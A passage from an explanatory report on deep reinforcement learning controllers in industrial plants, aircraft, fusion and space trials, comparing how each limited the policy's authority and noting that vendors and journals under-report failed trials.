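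| Astrobee robot | Yes | Low speed and weight | A short session |
| InnoCube satellite | Yes | No people nearby | Nine minutes |

The deep networks in the table ran for seconds, minutes or individual flights. The policy with years of service in a hazardous plant is not a deep network. None of these projects is known to have relied on a proof about the policy itself.

Most of these installations and trials limited the policy's authority in some way. Yokkaichi has the fullest set of safeguards, with two valves, fixed limits, independent interlocks and an operator who can take over. The X-62A gave its agents much more authority but kept a pilot on board. Nobody can take over a tokamak within milliseconds, so safety there depends on hardware limits and the short pulse. Having a person who can intervene is therefore common but not essential, provided something else can end the run safely.

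These conditions are easiest to meet in a plant that already has a separate safety system and hardest to meet on an airliner, which fits the order in which industries have moved toward deep reinforcement learning.

### Failures that nobody reports

Almost all public information about FKDPP comes from Yokogawa, its customers or articles based on their accounts. Gopalakrishnan mentions proofs of concept under way with several customers but describes only three successes. He doesn't say how many trials Yokogawa has started or how many customers stopped after a single trial.

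The successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many trials there were. If 20 plants tried a policy and five kept it, the vendor could publish five true success stories, and readers could not tell that three-quarters of the trials had failed. The companies that dropped the policy would have little reason to report a disappointing project, and a contract might forbid it. Researchers face a similar incentive, since a journal is more likely to accept a paper about a policy that held a plasma in a new shape than one about a policy that lost the plasma.

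The gap in the record also means we can't tell why installations failed. A plant may have dropped its policy because the simulator was poor, operators kept switching the policy off, the savings were small, or the safety review became too expensive. Only the expense of the safety review is clearly a verification problem.

Yokogawa could fill part of this gap now that AI control is a standard CENTUM function. It could publish how many plants run the function in closed loop, how often operators or interlocks override it, and how many plants later turn it off. Other companies could then estimate their own chances of success and include the override rate in their safety calculations.
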